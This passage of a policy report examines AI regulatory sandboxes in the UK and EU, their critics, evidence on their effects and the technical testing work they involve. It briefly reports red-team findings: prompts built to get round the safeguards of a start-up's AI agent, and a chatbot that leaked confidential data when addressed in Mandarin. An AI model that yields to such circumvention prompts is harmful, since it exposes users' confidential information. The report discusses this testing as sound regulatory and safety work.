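The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened the original financial sandbox in 2016, has two schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox, set up with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms data, computing power and software for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system in the market, and the FCA advises them on how to test and monitor it.

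The two schemes produce different evidence. A lender with good data and enough computing power can find out whether its model would have predicted past defaults. Only a live test can show whether customers understand a refusal or whether staff overrule the model when they should. But a live test can harm someone, for example by wrongly denying them a loan, so it needs a limit on the number of customers, a way to correct decisions and a clear stopping point. The Airlock avoids this danger by keeping AI output out of patient care, so it can't measure whether patients do better.

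### The proposal for an AI Growth Lab

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wants to go further, with a sandbox for the whole economy and powers to modify rules during a trial. It proposed this in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. The department argues that some laws needlessly assume that a person will do the work or that a product will stay the same after sale.

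Under the proposal, Parliament would pass an act allowing ministers to create sandboxes for particular uses of AI. Ministers would set up each one through secondary legislation, which would suspend or change specified rules for a limited time. Each company would need a licence setting out its safeguards, monitoring and restrictions. The lab could end a trial at any time. All other rules would still apply, and consumers would keep their rights to redress.

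The act would also name "red lines", rules that no sandbox could modify. DSIT intends these to include consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property, and it asked for views on the list.

One of the department's examples shows how hard it will be to draw these red lines. UK radiation rules require registered health professionals to take legal responsibility for each X-ray or scan and its interpretation, so AI may assist them but not work alone. DSIT suggests trialling autonomous AI in radiology. But those rules exist to protect patients from unnecessary radiation, so they look like the safety provisions the red lines are supposed to protect. The government would have to explain which parts of a safety law count as safety provisions. DSIT's other examples, such as delivery robots, are easier to defend. The robots face road and pavement laws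 that date in part from 1835.

DSIT offered two models for running the lab. The government could operate a single central lab, with sector regulators on an oversight committee. Companies would have one place to apply, and the lab could draw on the AI Security Institute's knowledge of advanced systems. Alternatively, a lead regulator could run each sandbox, with other regulators joining when a product crosses sectors. DSIT expects the central model to suit products with uses in many sectors, and the regulator-led model to suit heavily regulated fields. In a field like radiology, a regulator-led lab seems safer, because the people deciding whether to relax a rule would know why it exists and would have to deal with the consequences.

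After a successful trial, the government could make the change permanent for all companies, again through secondary legislation. Participants would then not have to withdraw a product when their exemption expires. However, Parliament can usually only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it. The evidence is also limited because a trial takes place under close supervision that would end once the rule changed for everyone. A small trial could also easily show that AI saves time but miss a rare, serious error.

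The economic case for sandboxes that modify the law is weaker than DSIT suggests. The department cites a 40% reduction in time to market, but that figure comes from the FCA's whole innovation programme, which also includes other support, so it can't show how much difference modifying the rules makes.

### The advisory version and the promised bill

On 8 June 2026 the government launched a more modest version for legal services, announced in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). Four regulators support it: the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, the Legal Services Board and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. They help companies understand how the existing rules fit together and look for unintended barriers in them. All legal requirements stay the same, and taking part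 does not count as approval. Applications were due to open later that summer.

The government chose legal services because of strong industry demand, and said that responses to its call for evidence supported the choice. Its announcement describes no objections from those responses. It quotes three supporters that might benefit from the lab: the software company Genie AI and the law firms Farringdon and Shoosmiths. They praise clearer guidance and the chance to test ideas alongside a regulator, and none asks for a rule to be suspended. That is natural at the launch of an advisory scheme, but it suggests that uncertainty about the rules can be as much of a problem for companies as the rules themselves.

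Modifying rules still needs an act of Parliament. In the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, the government promised a Regulating for Growth Bill with sandbox powers for the whole economy. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*, the AI sandboxes would cover sectors "where existing regulatory frameworks currently slow innovation". The bill could also allow some requirements to be permanently removed after successful trials, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. Pinsent Masons expected the government to introduce the bill in the following months.

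In September the government again promised powers to help businesses test and scale new technologies, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has introduced the bill since then, so the red lines and the choice between a central lab and labs led by regulators may still be open. In October it announced early work on another sandbox, for AI agents that defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

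### Gaps in the rules and obstacles to deployment

The MHRA uses the Airlock to look for risks that the safety rules do not cover well, and most of its recommendations call for more guidance, testing or monitoring. DSIT would use the proposed Growth Lab to look for rules that keep useful products off the market, and a successful trial would normally end with a rule being relaxed or removed.

Both approaches deal with human review. In its radiology example, DSIT argues that properly validated, high-performing models should not need a clinician to double-check their results. The Airlock's work suggests that clinicians may check less carefully once they trust a model. This could support DSIT's argument, because a careless check protects few patients, or it could be a reason to monitor the checks more closely. A Growth Lab trial could help settle this, but only if it counted missed diagnoses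 as well as time saved.

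## Do sandboxes teach regulators or relieve firms, and what work do they create?

The contrast between the Airlock and the Growth Lab reflects a wider dispute about sandboxes. Supporters say sandboxes give regulators evidence they can't easily get elsewhere, while critics see them as a way for companies to escape the law. Some legal scholars accept the idea but doubt that the EU's version gives companies enough reason to apply.

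### What regulators hope to learn

The OECD, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, held a webinar on AI sandboxes in November 2025. Its account of the discussion, *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, presents supervised testing as a way to spot risks early and refine requirements before they apply widely. Its most persuasive example is a pilot in Singapore, which paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin. The OECD sees less benefit where risks are low or the rules are already well established.

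Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, in *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right*, argue that the AI Act puts regulatory learning ahead of technological novelty. On their reading, an authority should admit a project because it raises a difficult legal question, even if its technology improves only modestly on what exists.

Some questions involve several laws at once, as in the German pilot, and a company can understand each law and still not know how they fit together. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from a research centre in Florence, collects the views of academics, officials and practitioners, several of whom think sandboxes are unusually well suited to finding conflicts between laws. One contributor objects to calling a sandbox a laboratory, because it usually has no hypothesis and no method that would make its results reproducible.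 That is a good reason not to generalise from a single trial, but a trial without a hypothesis can still reveal a problem worth knowing about, such as the leak in Mandarin.

### The case against sandboxes

The most developed critique is Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025). Allen, a law professor at American University, reviews the record of financial sandboxes and finds little support for extending the model to AI.

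One of her objections is that regulators see a skewed sample. A company that designed its product to comply with the law doesn't need a sandbox, and one that claims the law doesn't apply to it won't ask to join. Regulators then choose among the remaining firms, often without clear criteria.

She also expects sandboxes to encourage capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from an industry may gradually adopt its views, especially if they don't understand the technology well enough to question them. A sandbox increases this risk because the regulator has chosen the company and is partly responsible for its success. The regulator may then be reluctant to share what it learns with other regulators that supervise rival firms.

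Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on Canadian sandboxes for crypto trading platforms. Regulators there kept using sandbox arrangements to oversee platforms long after those firms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act when risks resembled familiar ones in the securities industry, or after serious consumer harm had drawn public attention.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, is more critical of sandboxes and opposes a US bill that would create them for AI in financial services. Skerry's *Fact Sheet* for the group draws heavily on Allen and describes sandboxes as a convenient way to evade consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. Skerry also argues that when a product lies outside the regulator's expertise, the regulator ends up learning from the company.

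Much of this criticism concerns the suspension of rules, so it applies more directly to the proposed Growth Lab than to the EU's sandboxes, where the AI Act still applies and participants mainly get protection from fines. The arguments about skewed samples and capture apply to both. Allen's doubts about the value of generative AI are less convincing now because they rest partly on failures from 2024, such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but her points about regulators don't depend on those doubts.

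Allen prefers an innovation hub, an office that answers companies' questions without suspending any rules. She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations, written with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. The German pilot fits this finding, because its companies received useful guidance even though nobody tested their products. The Airlock is a counterexample, because talking with TORTUS could not have shown that one of its safeguards worked only in virtual tests.

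### Will companies apply?

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, gives several reasons why a company might stay out of a sandbox. It may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. Those officials may discover that the product is far from ready, and they can stop the tests. The company remains liable for harm and does not receive a certificate when it leaves.

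A firm can also get help outside a sandbox by putting questions to the AI Office's service desk, paying for private testing or, once the harmonised standards exist, following those. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms with good lawyers and testing teams may regard a sandbox as a delay. Small firms have more to gain, but if they are the main applicants, regulators will learn little about the companies whose products reach the most people.

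One remedy would be a presumption of conformity for companies that complete a sandbox, so that they don't have to prove the same thing twice. Novelli and colleagues, quoted by Ahern, favour this as a way to make later assessments "genuinely simplified and accelerated".

The objection to a presumption of compliance is that it would give unsafe products credibility they had not earned. Ahern quotes Lezgioğlu Özer's warning that participation in financial sandboxes can create "a false perception of safety and compliance in the market". This danger is greater when a sandbox examines only some of the legal requirements, or when the company changes the product afterwards. A presumption limited to the version and requirements that the authority tested would be easier to defend.

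Even that would give companies more reason to seek out a lenient sandbox and pressure the officials supervising them. Until authorities test to a similar standard, the case against a presumption seems stronger. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which its sandbox offers some assurance of compliance but leaves certification to the notified bodies.

### What the best study measured

The best quantitative evidence comes from the UK's financial sandbox, which firms entered at different times. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues used these differences in timing to compare what participants raised before and after entry with what similar firms outside raised. Entry increased the capital raised by about 15% and the probability of raising any by about 50%. Participants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

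This is good evidence that the sandbox helped the firms inside it, but the reason is less certain. Supervision may have reduced investors' uncertainty about the product and the rules. As Allen points out, the study doesn't rule out that investors simply treated admission as an endorsement by the regulator. If they did, some of the money may have been diverted from equally good firms that the regulator turned away.

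The study can't show whether regulators learned anything. Investors fund a company because they expect a return, and a lending product can be profitable while treating some customers badly. To measure learning, a researcher would have to check whether the authority later gave better guidance or found faults sooner in other companies' products. Measuring public safety would require data on injuries, complaints or wrongful refusals, both for sandboxed products and for similar products that had not been through a sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues caution that their results do not show that sandboxes benefit society overall.

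Allen concluded in 2025 that independent evidence was still scarce and mostly about benefits to participants. A year later, the CybeRights Center note found little robust analysis even of those benefits. The EU has put sandboxes into successive laws despite this lack of evidence, even though it professes a preference for evidence-based policy.

### From one test to a better rule

For a test to improve supervision elsewhere, someone must observe a problem, record it, share the record, and change guidance or a rule because of it. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence and applies it to Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent questions users and helps write the risk assessment that data protection law requires for some uses of personal data. Covenance took part in a pilot run by EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps member states prepare their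 sandboxes.

Testers found that prompts designed to get round the agent's safeguards sometimes worked, and that its performance differed significantly between English, Italian and French. Covenance added safeguards, and a second test showed an improvement. The testers recorded results with and without the safeguards so that the authority could see how much protection the safeguards provided.

Covenance had to pay to run the AI model during the pilot's tests, which limited how many the testers could do. If this is common, sandbox evidence will favour companies that can afford more testing. Buscemi and colleagues describe possible next steps, in which EUSAiR would report the problem to the AI Office, which could consider shared computing or cost-sharing. They count one gap in the rules as closed because the Commission published a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content in June 2026,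 though nothing in their account suggests that the pilot influenced it.

Confidentiality can interrupt this process early, because a company has most reason to keep its exit report private when its product has failed. In the CybeRights note, several contributors consider failures especially informative because they show which safeguards don't work in real use.

Small samples also weaken the evidence from sandboxes. One start-up's results may not apply to a bank or a hospital. No data protection specialists took part in testing Covenance's product, so the testers had to assume what the correct answers were. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that one organisation's experience is too little evidence to justify changing EU rules. National authorities, the AI Office and the European AI Board first have to combine many such experiences, which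 is difficult if each sandbox reports in its own format.

Regulators can lose much of what they learn when staff leave. There is rarely an agreed threshold for how robust or unbiased a system must be, so officials rely on judgement. If they leave without recording their reasons, the authority still has their decision but may be unable to apply the same reasoning to the next product. Delay also makes the lessons harder to apply, because a company can change its software within days, while national guidance may take months and a new standard or law may take years.

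Without a sandbox, though, regulators may never record a fault found at one firm. In a separate research project, Buscemi and colleagues also tested the customer chatbot of Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. They found no open discrimination, but its safety filter rejected some requests connected with certain communities and accepted similar requests connected with others. The bank decided to correct this but had no duty to report it, because the Act's formal reporting is for more serious matters. A sandbox authority would at least have had to record the problem. Without one, another bank with the same fault would have learned of it only from the researchers' paper.

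### How far this reaches the most capable models

Sandboxes test the most capable general-purpose models only through the products built on them. Covenance's agent ran on an American language model, and the pilot showed how well the safeguards around that agent worked, but little about what the same model could do in other software with fewer safeguards.

Evidence also reaches rule-makers differently for high-risk products and for AI models. For high-risk products, national authorities stand between companies and the EU institutions and can gather experience from many cases. For models, the AI Office deals with developers directly. A scientific panel can warn the Office about dangerous models, but the panel has no supervisory powers, and Buscemi and colleagues doubt whether it can fill the national authorities' role.

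Sandboxes could be more useful for AI agents. An agent's risks depend partly on the tools and permissions a company gives it and on whether staff can interrupt it. An authority can examine all of these in a supervised trial. Such trials require people who understand agents, and participants in the OECD webinar did not resolve how public bodies would find or train them.

### The work, task by task

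Much of the work falls to public authorities, but they share it with research institutes, test facilities and the companies themselves.

| Task | Who does it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting applicants | Authority staff | Judging whether the Act covers a system, whether it is ready to test and whether its legal question matters to others |
| Writing the sandbox plan | Authority lawyers, outside engineers, the company's product and compliance staff | Turning a legal duty into something people can test |
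| Designing technical tests | Research institutes, test facilities, private testers, the company's developers | Programming, model evaluation, security testing, knowledge of the sector |
| Assessing effects on rights | Data protection and equality bodies, academics, civil society groups | Discrimination and privacy law, interviewing affected people |
| Supervising the trial | Authority project managers, sector regulators | Coordination, and the confidence to stop a test |
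| Writing exit reports and guidance | Authority lawyers with the testers | Explaining technical results to companies, inspectors and the public |

Selecting sandbox participants is difficult. Spain's call for applicants gave innovation or technical complexity 20% of the score, but Ahern notes that judging innovation is not a skill regulators usually have. One contributor to the CybeRights note suggests requiring applicants to name the specific issue their project would test. Officials could then compare legal questions, which they are better equipped to judge.

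Planning requires lawyers and engineers to understand each other. To assess robustness, an engineer will look for a benchmark and a lawyer will read Article 15 of the Act, and neither can easily check the other's work. Planning also needs people who know the customers. In the Luxembourg bank project, the researchers and bank staff expanded the list of characteristics for bias testing from seven to eleven. The customer service team then drafted more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German.

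Work on rights includes measuring how often staff overrule a system and checking whether they have the time and authority to do so. Patients, workers and other affected people can point out harms that a benchmark misses, but CybeRights warns that they need money, accessible material and time to take part.

Supervising a sandbox involves a good deal of project management. Luxembourg's sandbox brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies, and someone has to make sure they don't give a company contradictory advice. Other countries bring in outsiders. Spain has a panel of experts, and in Brazil a partner university trains participants before the experiments begin.

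### Technical testing with the Sandbox Configurator

The Sandbox Configurator, open-source software from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the University of Luxembourg, shows what the technical work involves. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes the software in detail.

A user first fills in a form about the system's purpose, sector and likely risks. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the user must check because the model sometimes gets the sector wrong or leaves out affected groups. A tester then chooses from ten sets of tests on topics such as bias, resistance to manipulation and changes in data. The software puts the results into a common format, shows lawyers and engineers different views of them, and produces a report. The common format would help authorities learn by letting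 them compare results from different sandboxes.

In the developers' model, the tester chooses the tests in consultation with the company, which could hide weaknesses by favoring tests that its product will pass. The authority can demand a minimum set, and the report lists the tests performed so that officials can look for omissions. But officials can spot omissions only if they know which tests a competent examiner would have chosen.

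LIST used part of the software in the Covenance pilot, and EUSAiR attached the resulting report to its exit report. The testers ran the tests outside the Configurator and imported the results. The pilot therefore showed that the software can organise evidence for a regulator, but it did not try out the automated testing or the tamper-evident log. The developers found that technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently, so the software doesn't remove the need for judgement.

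### Contractors and the authority's own learning

In that pilot, EUSAiR's legal experts stood in for the national authority and LIST did the testing. This was reasonable for a rehearsal, but the people who learned most worked for a research project and an institute, neither of which will inspect Covenance's competitors.

A real authority that outsourced all its testing could end up in a similar position. It would have a report, but its staff might not know why the tester had rejected other tests or how easily a different prompt would have changed the result. Allen argues that regulators without technical expertise can't critically evaluate what companies tell them, and the same is true of contractors' reports.

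Outside testers such as the EU's testing facilities work with many clients, so they may notice a recurring fault that an authority with a dozen participants would miss. An authority could benefit from their experience and still learn for itself if its own engineers set the minimum tests, watched some of them and repeated a few. It would need to budget for those engineers from the start. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the 2019 UN and Cambridge report said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need.
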